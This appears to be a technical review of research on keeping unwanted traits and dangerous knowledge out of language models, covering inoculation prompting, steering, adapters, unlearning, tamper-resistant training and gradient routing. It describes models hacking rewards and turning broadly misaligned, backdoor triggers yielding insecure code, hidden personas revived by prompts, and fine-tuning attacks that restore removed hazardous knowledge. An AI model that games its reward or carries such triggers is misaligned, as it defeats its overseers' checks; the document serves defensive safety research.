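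Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack their rewards in realistic reinforcement learning and then became misaligned more broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt presenting the hacking as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%. The models still learned to hack. The prompt appears to break an association, probably acquired in pre-training, between cheating and being a malicious character.

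In reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat also makes the model try more cheats, which then earn reward. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) proposed recontextualisation to avoid this. The model writes its attempts under a prompt that discourages cheating, and the training step treats them as if they had come from a prompt that permits it. Suppose the model cheats on 5% of attempts under the first prompt and would cheat on 60% under the second. The attempts used for training then contain far less cheating than the model would produce under the permissive prompt, so training on them lowers the rate of cheating under that prompt. By the formula above, some of the decrease should carry over to neutral prompts, although rewarding the remaining cheats would push the rate back up. Tan and colleagues cite the work as evidence that the approach can reduce the gaming of a flawed reward.

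### Vectors and adapters

Prompts can't elicit everything. A safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech, and no instruction makes a model use a skill it doesn't have. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on the activations instead:

h ← h + αv

The vector v is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite, and α sets the steering strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. If fitting the data requires a shift of 5 along v and steering supplies 4, the weights have to learn only 1, and only that shift remains when the vector is removed. If steering supplied 7, the weights would learn a shift of −2.

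Inoculation adapters, which GRAFT's tests also included, use frozen weights to supply the unwanted trait during training. The developer trains a second adapter on the real task alongside the frozen one, then deploys only the second. *Inoculation Adapters* compared this method with prompts, steering and two other methods on nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits. The plain adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than prompts or steering did. Versions with trainable gates, which adjust the frozen adapter's strength for each token, kept more of the wanted traits than the plain adapter but suppressed the unwanted ones less.

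Two controls support the proposed mechanism. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait helped much less than one trained on the target trait. Adapters trained on general chats with the trait added worked about as well as ones trained on the task's own questions, so the adapter's training data doesn't need to match the task.

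One of the two other methods, concept ablation fine-tuning, deletes the unwanted direction from the activations during training instead of adding it. On average, it did worse than prompts or steering. This is weak evidence that supplying a trait works better than erasing it, although the researchers had to adapt the method for the comparison.

The adapters had their clearest advantage on traits that prompts could not elicit. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not use when told to. The goal was a model that spoke French but did not know the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to speak French, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training, and did not reliably learn the cipher. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned the cipher. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods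 in all three tests of this kind, while steering worked in two.

### When the behaviour comes back

The most serious objection to inoculation prompts is that the model may learn to behave badly whenever a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models rarely gave misaligned answers without a system prompt, but often did so when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt did not have this effect on models that had not been fine-tuned or had been fine-tuned on secure code.

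In another experiment, a small part of the training data consisted of personal questions, in a distinctive format, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Models trained on this data without inoculation said their name was Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format. Ten models were trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of replies. Adding the instruction back raised the rate to close to 100%, higher than without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close copies of that prompt brought it back.

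A likely reason is that every training example contained the instruction. Examples without it, or with a similar but harmless one instead, could have taught the model when not to produce the behaviour.

The inoculation prompt brings back less misalignment when training looks more like reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1, trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, was misaligned in 11.6% of replies under the inoculation prompt after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Under harmless or opposite prompts, the rate fell to zero. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training examples lowered the rate under the original prompt from 18.4% in an earlier run to 3.1%. Anthropic's training used both self-written answers and reasoning, which may be why it worked so well. But the 75–90% figure comes from tests with their ordinary prompts,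 so it doesn't show how the models would behave under prompts resembling the one used in training. A version that rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuned on them did not prevent misalignment.

The problem also occurs without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o without one on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template.

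An adapter avoids part of the problem because no user can type it back in. In three settings where inoculation prompts left triggers, the researchers found no new triggers with the plain adapter but found some with the gated versions. An automated search through 20 conversations per model also found none for the plain adapter, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

### Behaviours that nobody foresaw

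A frozen helper supplies only what the developer put into it. If the model discovers a cheat that the helper doesn't make more likely, the error on that cheat is as large as it would be without the helper, so the kept weights learn it in full. GRAFT's forget adapter, by contrast, could share in learning it. Wichers and colleagues list the need to know the behaviour in advance as a limitation of their method.

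An instruction can describe the unwanted behaviour broadly. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data in which a secret trigger led to insecure code. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without naming the trigger or marking the affected examples, made the trigger largely ineffective. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective. However, a vague instruction may elicit little of the behaviour or suppress useful traits as well.

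Another reply is to let the helper find the shortcut. In Mendelson and Belinkov's comparison, the small general helper was a miniature version of BERT that was given no information about word overlap. It was too weak to learn much beyond shortcuts, and the models trained with it did best on the difficult pairs. This works if the unwanted solution is easier to learn than the wanted one, which is true of a trivial test function but not of a cheat that only a capable coding agent could devise.

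### What stays in the weights

Removing a helper prompt or vector deletes nothing that the model learned, because every update went into weights that the developer keeps. Tan and colleagues found that prompts could bring back inoculated traits fairly easily, and they distinguish inoculation from unlearning for this reason. They suggest that the trait becomes tied to a context, much as gradient routing ties it to a region of the network, but a developer can delete only the region. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave on request.

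This may be acceptable for a disposition, since a coding assistant that cheats only when asked is better than one that cheats by default. It is not acceptable for dangerous knowledge, because the people a developer worries about will ask for it.

Discarding an adapter deletes what the developer taught it beforehand. It is less clear whether the adapter also absorbs anything from the task data. *Inoculation Adapters* hypothesises that whatever the second adapter still learns of the trait will build on the frozen one and stop working without it, which would be a form of absorption. The cipher test is the closest these methods come to keeping a capability out of a model, but the untreated model learned the cipher badly. Its decoded French scored only a little above 0.2 out of 1, and the researchers report no attempt to teach the cipher to the treated models afterwards.

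## Do unlearning and adversarial training keep dangerous knowledge from being relearned?

They mostly do not. Unlearning methods train a finished model to forget chosen knowledge. In tests up to late 2026, models usually failed questions about that knowledge after unlearning, but a little further training brought most of it back. Two approaches have done better: training against simulated relearning, which slows relearning but damages the model, and copying an unlearned model's behaviour into a fresh network, which has worked well in small experiments.

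Relearning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the test researchers usually use for dangerous knowledge, a set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Random guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but not that knowledge itself, to avoid publishing anything dangerous.

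### Three ways to push knowledge out

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, raising the loss on the forget set. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this formula gives training no stopping point. The gradient that lowers the correct token's probability grows as the model gets worse at predicting that token.

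Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this method to remove Korean from a small model trained on English and Korean. The loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 35. Guessing at random among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, so the model did far worse than one that knew no Korean. As with the adversary whose loss rose above the level of guessing, an extreme score doesn't show that the information is gone.

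Maximum-entropy unlearning instead trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget text, and the gradient shrinks as the output approaches that target. In the same experiment, the Korean loss settled at 12.4, and the English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

RMU, which Cloud and colleagues compared with gradient routing, works on the activations. Its loss, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, is in essence

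L = ‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) and h(x_r) are one layer's activations for forget and retain text, and h₀ gives the original model's activations. The vector u is random but fixed, and c sets its length. The first term pushes the activations for all forget text towards the same random vector, while the second keeps those for retain text close to the original model's. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that steering forget text this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it writes wrong or nonsensical answers.

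*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If the model maps both facts to the same point, later layers can't distinguish them and must give the same answer about both parents. Edwards and Storkey warned about this collapse across all inputs, whereas RMU confines it to the forget set. The earlier layers still have to distinguish forget text from other text to map it to that point.

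Like adversarial removal, all three methods optimise a measurable sign that the knowledge is gone, and a model can show that sign while keeping the knowledge. But none of them has a learned opponent, so the training target is fixed and training doesn't cycle.

Unlearning can still be sensitive to the learning rate. When Lee and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove multiplication and division from another small model, a learning rate of 7 millionths left accuracy on those operations at 83%, while 8 millionths cut it to 1.5%. Accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 18% at 20 millionths but was 80% at 30 millionths.

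### Hidden or gone?

If an unlearned model answers correctly after being retrained on the facts it was meant to forget, the facts may have been in its weights all along, or the retraining may have taught them afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate these explanations. They made a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

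They similarly define a fact as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after successful removal would not differ in any predictable way from those of the model that had learned 1948.

A toy model illustrates why retraining on some unlearned facts could revive others. Suppose the strength of a network's answer about fact i is aᵢ × b, where aᵢ is how firmly the early layers store that fact and b is how strongly later layers use facts of this kind. Unlearning can reduce every answer to zero by setting b to zero while leaving each aᵢ at 1. Retraining on any of the facts then raises b, which restores the others too. If unlearning had instead set each aᵢ to zero, retraining would restore only the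 facts in the retraining data.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They kept the loss of general accuracy to 5% or less. The facts to be unlearned came from pre-training and included dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping questions removed. After retraining, the unlearned models' accuracy on the held-out facts was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

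Guessing slightly inflates that ratio. If the original model scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original's margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge still survived. RMU left the dates recoverable even at a strength that cut general accuracy to 25%, so gentle unlearning doesn't explain this.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Most were still recoverable after RMU, but the ratio was below 35% for the other two methods. A control model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods left little recoverable knowledge. In an earlier version of the experiment, these facts came back too, but a few names in the dataset had two different birthdays, and correcting this changed the result. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore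 make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pre-training.

The test can reveal hidden knowledge but can't prove that none is left. If each fact had its own b, retraining on some facts might not revive the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by making a model hide certain birthdays while still answering questions about others. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

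### Rehearsing the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made relearning part of the training objective. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), minimises

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

The developer will release the weights θ, and attack(θ) denotes those weights after a simulated attempt to relearn the forgotten knowledge. L_TR is low if the attacked model still lacks the knowledge, and L_retain protects general ability.

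TAR first scrambles the model's representations of the text it should forget, much as RMU does. It then runs 750 rounds of training. Each round simulates a 64-step fine-tuning attack, measures L_TR at points along the way, and uses the gradients to update the weights from before the attack. Computing the exact gradients would require working backwards through every step of the attack, so TAR treats the change made by the attack as a constant and applies the gradients at the attacked weights directly to the original weights.

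TAR, unlike the unlearning methods above, trains the model against a simulated attacker. It also avoids the lag that weakens adversarial removal, because the attacker starts afresh from the model's current weights in each round. However, this training prepares the model only for the kinds of attack it simulates.

The results depended on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high cross-entropy after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss then fell again. Rewarding high entropy eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

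A plateau in the loss landscape is more useful against relearning than a high starting loss. Suppose each step of relearning closes 5% of the remaining distance to the old ability, so about 4% is left after 64 steps. If the starting distance doubles, an attacker needs only 14 more steps to get equally close. If the landscape is instead ten times flatter, so that each step closes 0.5%, 73% of the distance is left after 64 steps. Only 8% is left after 500 steps, however, so a gentle slope delays relearning but doesn't prevent it.

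Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, average accuracy on the biology questions was 35.2% with TAR, compared with 64.9% with RMU, 65.8% with maximum entropy and 70.5% for the untreated model. TAR also lowered accuracy on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects. Training used eight high-end graphics processors and about 48,000 simulated steps, whereas Lee and colleagues ran RMU for 90 to 500 steps.

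TAR's protection depended on which attacks the researchers had included in training. One kind of attack had raised an earlier version's accuracy to 58.7%. After the researchers added a short form of that attack to training, accuracy under the longer form reached only 29.7%.

Latent adversarial training uses a different opponent, which changes the model's activations instead of its weights. Let f be the layers up to some point in the network and g the layers after it, so that the output is g(f(x) + δ), where δ is the opponent's change. For each batch of harmful requests, the version that *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) gives for training refusals alternates between two losses:

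attack: −ln P(harmful reply) − ln(1 − P(harmless reply))

defence: −ln P(harmless reply) − ln(1 − P(harmful reply))

Training first adjusts δ, a change to the model's activations, to lower the attack loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the defence loss with δ in place. A further loss term, calculated without δ, preserves the model's replies to ordinary requests. Changing the activations might expose knowledge that no prompt in the training set would reach, so the model has to withstand that as well. But the attack never changes the weights, so the method doesn't train the model directly against relearning.

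### Later tests of the defences

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested each against adversarial prompts and tampering, which means changing the model's weights or activations. For five of the methods, the table gives accuracy on the biology questions and a score out of 10 for written conversation. Like RMU, representation noising pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random values, but it does so at every layer.

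| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Prompts recovered little of the unlearned knowledge, but fine-tuning reversed the unlearning from the leading methods within 16 steps. Latent adversarial training did not improve RMU here, though the two rows come from models at different stages of unlearning, so the small differences between them mean little.

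TAR resisted tampering far better than the others, but the model could barely write fluent text. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the damage to this kind of model with multiple-choice questions. Che and colleagues also found only a moderate drop on these questions (from 64% to 54%), so a model can apparently pick correct answers while being almost useless in conversation.

TAR's durability is also less certain than it first appeared. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original evaluations of TAR and representation noising with small changes. Shuffling the attacker's data differently was enough to make both defences fail in some runs. In response, Tamirisa and colleagues found a software fault that had made their test attacks reuse data orders from training. After they fixed it, TAR held consistently for 500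 steps, but results varied at 1,000 steps. The first version of their paper had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

Random variation still makes methods hard to compare. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) attacked models protected by representation noising with three random seeds and obtained harmfulness scores of 16, 44 and 37, where lower is better. A newer method, BECON, scored 27, 25 and 25. Representation noising looks better on the first seed alone, but BECON has the lower average. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a systematic stress test for such safeguards.

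Some defences that need less compute train the model so that small changes to its weights do little to undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation does this by finding the small weight change that would undo the most unlearning, then training the model to withstand it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a result in which sharpness-aware minimisation matched TAR's robustness with much less compute. But in Lee and colleagues' experiments with Korean and arithmetic, both sharpness-aware minimisation and representation noising weakened considerably under longer relearning.

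Newer work has also tried to unlearn tendencies such as sycophancy. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that earlier methods gave almost no protection against relearning them, while its own method did better over ten passes through the relearning data. A safety-trained model rarely shows a harmful tendency, so the method has to bring it out before unlearning can target it. Skipping that step reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% on three tests, but made no difference on WMDP, where the model shows its knowledge by default.

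*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) sets the harder goal of keeping a model from learning the capability from entirely new data while preserving the model's usefulness. Even a model that had never seen the dangerous knowledge would fail to meet this goal if it could learn normally.

None of this work had solved the problem by August 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review, concludes that dozens of fine-tuning steps have consistently undone the best unlearning methods, and that methods that simulate attacks during training each protect against only a narrow class of them. By comparison, the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps.

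### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Unlearning may fail only because the resulting model doesn't closely match one that never learned the knowledge. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone, as a perfect example of a model that had never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

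When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A network that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Since all three models had behaved almost identically before fine-tuning, the difference must have been in their weights. The same happened with arithmetic.

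The model of stored facts shows how large the difference can be. For a single fact, the answer strength is a × b, the target is 1, the squared-error loss is ½(1 − ab)², and the step size is 0.1. The answer reaches half its target strength in 6 steps in the imitating model, where a is still 1 and b is 0, compared with 48 steps in a fresh network, where both start at 0.01. Each parameter's slope is proportional to the other parameter, so a stored feature speeds up learning even when it has no effect on the output.

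Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an unlearned model. They applied gradient ascent, maximum entropy or RMU, then trained a randomly initialised student to copy the result (distillation). The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. In the language experiment, half of the students' training text was Korean, but the teacher they copied no longer made useful predictions about it. The quality of the student depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, for example, RMU damaged wanted skills more than maximum entropy did and left more of the unwanted ones, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

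Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. This method, called UNDO, starts the student from

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Larger values of α destroy more of the information left in the weights but make the repair take longer. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting made the model as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. That computation is in addition to what the developer used to train the original model.

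The results were weaker on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning, but its balance between forgetting and general knowledge was similar to that of other methods. With α at 0.25, accuracy on general knowledge fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, the value Lee and colleagues had used in their smaller comparisons, it fell to 25%, the level of guessing. They had repaired the model with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original training data, and expect developers with more computing power to do better. Applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to the cost for the many developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

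## Does knowledge confined to a module stay out once the module is deleted?

In small experiments, the knowledge mostly stayed out after the module was deleted. Enough training could still restore it, but this took about as much training as teaching it to a model trained on filtered data, and far more than restoring it in a model that had undergone unlearning.

Gradient masking alone can confine only knowledge the model hasn't learned yet. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested a masking rule on a model that had already finished pre-training. After the module was deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The rule stops the remaining parameters from learning from new text, but it doesn't remove the knowledge they already hold. The paper's own method adds two mechanisms that help move existing knowledge into the module,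 and with both, less of it remained after deletion.

### Which text updates which parameters

The masking rule in that test comes from selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues' version of gradient routing. The developer reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer as forget parameters. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, these were 1 of 32 heads and 64 of either 2,048 or 4,096 neurons. The method treats each piece of text according to its label.

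| Training text | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Active, learn | Active, frozen |
| Labelled retain | Switched off | Active, learn |
| Unlabelled | Active, learn | Active, learn |

Switching off the forget parameters on known retain text teaches the rest of the model to work without them. The one-feature model of absorption shows why this helps. Let the feature be a general skill such as grammar, with a in the forget parameters, b in the retain parameters, and a target of 1 for a + b. If every example updated both, each would end at 0.5, and deleting the forget parameters would halve the skill. When a is switched off on the labelled retain text, the error there is 1 − b, so training keeps raising b until it reaches 1. On the remaining examples, a + b is then too high, so training pushes a back towards 0. The end point is the same even if only a tenth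 of the text has a retain label, though training takes longer to reach it.

The drawback is that virology text mistakenly labelled as retain trains the retain parameters while nothing is active to absorb it. In the one-feature model, such examples would eventually move all the knowledge into b. A developer should therefore give the retain label only to text that is almost certainly harmless and leave doubtful text unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues used retain labels for only 10% to 25% of their harmless text. They also tested deliberate labelling errors, but never gave unwanted text a retain label, so those tests don't cover this error.

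### How much leaks through unlabelled text?

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They define it as a ratio:

routing leakage = forget tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled forget tokens

To find the numerator, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the retain text plus varying amounts of Spanish, then found which amount gave the same loss on Spanish as the routed model had after deletion. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.007. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual.

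In the largest model (64 million parameters), leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that the method may improve with scale.

Part of that trend could come from the definition of leakage. In the one-feature model with a fifth of the forget data unlabelled, b ends at 1/6. With a step size of 0.01, ordinary training reaches 1/6 after about 18 examples. Leakage is that count divided by the number of unlabelled examples the routed model trained on, so it is 1.8% for 1,000 examples and 0.18% for 10,000, although the model kept the same amount of knowledge. The largest model in the experiment also trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, and its forget parameters made up a smaller share of the network, so model size was not the only thing that changed.

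Leakage could also look too low if deletion makes a model assign unrealistically low probabilities to Spanish words. Shilov and colleagues guarded against this in most of their results by fitting a correction to the score of each word in the vocabulary, but they left it out when they measured leakage.

With the correction in place, masking still removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever some Spanish was unlabelled, especially when 40% to 80% of the Spanish text was labelled. When all of it was labelled, filtering removed Spanish just as well. Masking usually hurt English performance more than filtering did, and the difference was greatest when the labels were good. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained with masking finished with about the same English loss as a filtered model had 80% of the way through training.

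The gradient measurements that supported absorption only partly explain the low leakage. The retain parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is surprising if they learned so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters, though they did not measure it. For example, an update from a Spanish story might improve how the model handles plots or punctuation without teaching it any Spanish words.

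### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from their Wikipedia model, a harder test than separating stories in two languages, which are easy to tell apart. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article one label, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. They added no artificial errors to the labels, but the labels were still imperfect because articles on medicine or chemistry often contain some biology.

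They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much of its training computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Low figures are better for biology and high figures for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
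|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The extra loss was spread over many words, so a few extreme failures don't explain it. Repeating the experiment with military topics gave similar results.

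Masking did worst on general topics. The filtered models exceeded 100% on these topics because the computation saved on biology was used to train them on more general text. Shilov and colleagues put the penalty from masking at 5% of training computation in their main analysis and at 6% elsewhere in the same paper. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, either figure would be a large expense.

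They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology text and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model. Each training step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology text.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 350 | 92 million |

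The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery after masking took about two thirds as much text. The gap between masking and RMU is large, but the one between masking and the weak filter is too small to show that masking is better.

The routed model was slightly worse on general topics, which might by itself have slowed its relearning of biology. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was about the same as the routed model's or slightly higher. In this comparison, the routed model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its worse general performance may therefore explain its small advantage over weak filtering, but it doesn't explain why masking resists relearning so much better than RMU. The routed model's biology loss also fell faster at first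 than the weakly filtered model's, so masking had probably hidden some of the knowledge instead of keeping it out.

Even before the forget parameters were deleted, the model was not good at biology, which would make it less useful as a full version for trusted users. It matched an ordinary model trained with only 15% of the computation, presumably because a few dozen neurons per layer had to learn the subject almost alone. Letting biology text also update some shared parameters, and enlarging the forget region, raised this to 70%. After deletion, that version kept 12%, compared with 1% for the strict one.

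### A switch for each subject

Some users need dangerous knowledge for good reasons. A vaccine laboratory needs virology, and a security team needs to know how attacks work. Training a separately filtered model for each group would require a full training run for every version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues describe gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which aims to produce all the versions in one run.

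GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer:

layer output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

The core is always active, and each module has a switch m, set to 1 (on) or 0 (off). On text labelled as virology, the virology module is also active and learns from every batch, while the core learns from only a chosen fraction of these batches. On general text, the core learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is also active and learns. This prepares the core to work with or without a module. To remove virology from the finished model, the developer sets that module's switch to 0 or deletes the module.

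How often restricted text updates the shared parameters determines much of the trade-off. The researchers measure performance with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = steps an ordinary model needs to reach this loss ÷ steps in its full training

A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, the shared parameters learned from either none or all of the batches on restricted topics. Learning from all of them raised the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on deleted topics. In their main comparisons, Roland and colleagues let 30% to 50% of restricted batches update the shared parameters.

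A model can still partly predict text on a deleted topic, because much of what helps is knowledge of ordinary English, so the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the topic. The table gives ratios for the children's stories, before and after fine-tuning on 128 stories from each deleted topic. MaxEnt is the maximum-entropy unlearning method. The adapter method trains a model on general text alone, freezes it, and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each topic.

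| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Separate adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column of the table. One test prompt described a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien stories was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

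The larger experiments used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. An 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens of each subject. The general text included other scientific papers in the same format, so that the modules would not just learn what a paper looks like. GRAM, filtering and separate adapters again performed about equally well at removing subjects and resisting recovery, but fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect.

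Four modules that can be switched on or off independently give 16 possible versions of one model. With all four adapters on, performance fell in every subject. GRAM's virology performance did not change when the other three modules were on, although the model had never trained on labelled text with all four active. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

### Does removal improve with size?

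Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. The compute ratio on deleted subjects fell as models grew, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while large ones also learn facts found only in the restricted text. Deletion or filtering therefore leaves a larger model missing more of what the ordinary model would have learned.

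The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. The researchers note in their summary that larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried about what a model could help someone do needs to know its absolute performance on those subjects, which a falling ratio doesn't show.

Recovery also became harder as models grew, but the attacker's budget stayed fixed. At every size, the attacker had about 0.5 million tokens of each subject and could train on them up to 200 times. Those tokens were roughly a fifth of what the smallest model would have seen of a subject in ordinary training, but only about 0.2% for the largest. The trend may therefore reflect the attacker's small budget more than how deeply the knowledge was removed. Recovery took 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, so a test with 0.5 million can't show whether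 GRAM would withstand a determined attacker.

### When half the labels are missing

With complete labels, GRAM has no clear advantage over filtering for a developer who needs only one version of a model. The comparison changed when Roland and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels removed. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on the core and every module for this text and updated them all.

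After the researchers removed all four subjects, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and separate adapters. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the margins of error on the removed subjects were about 0.01.

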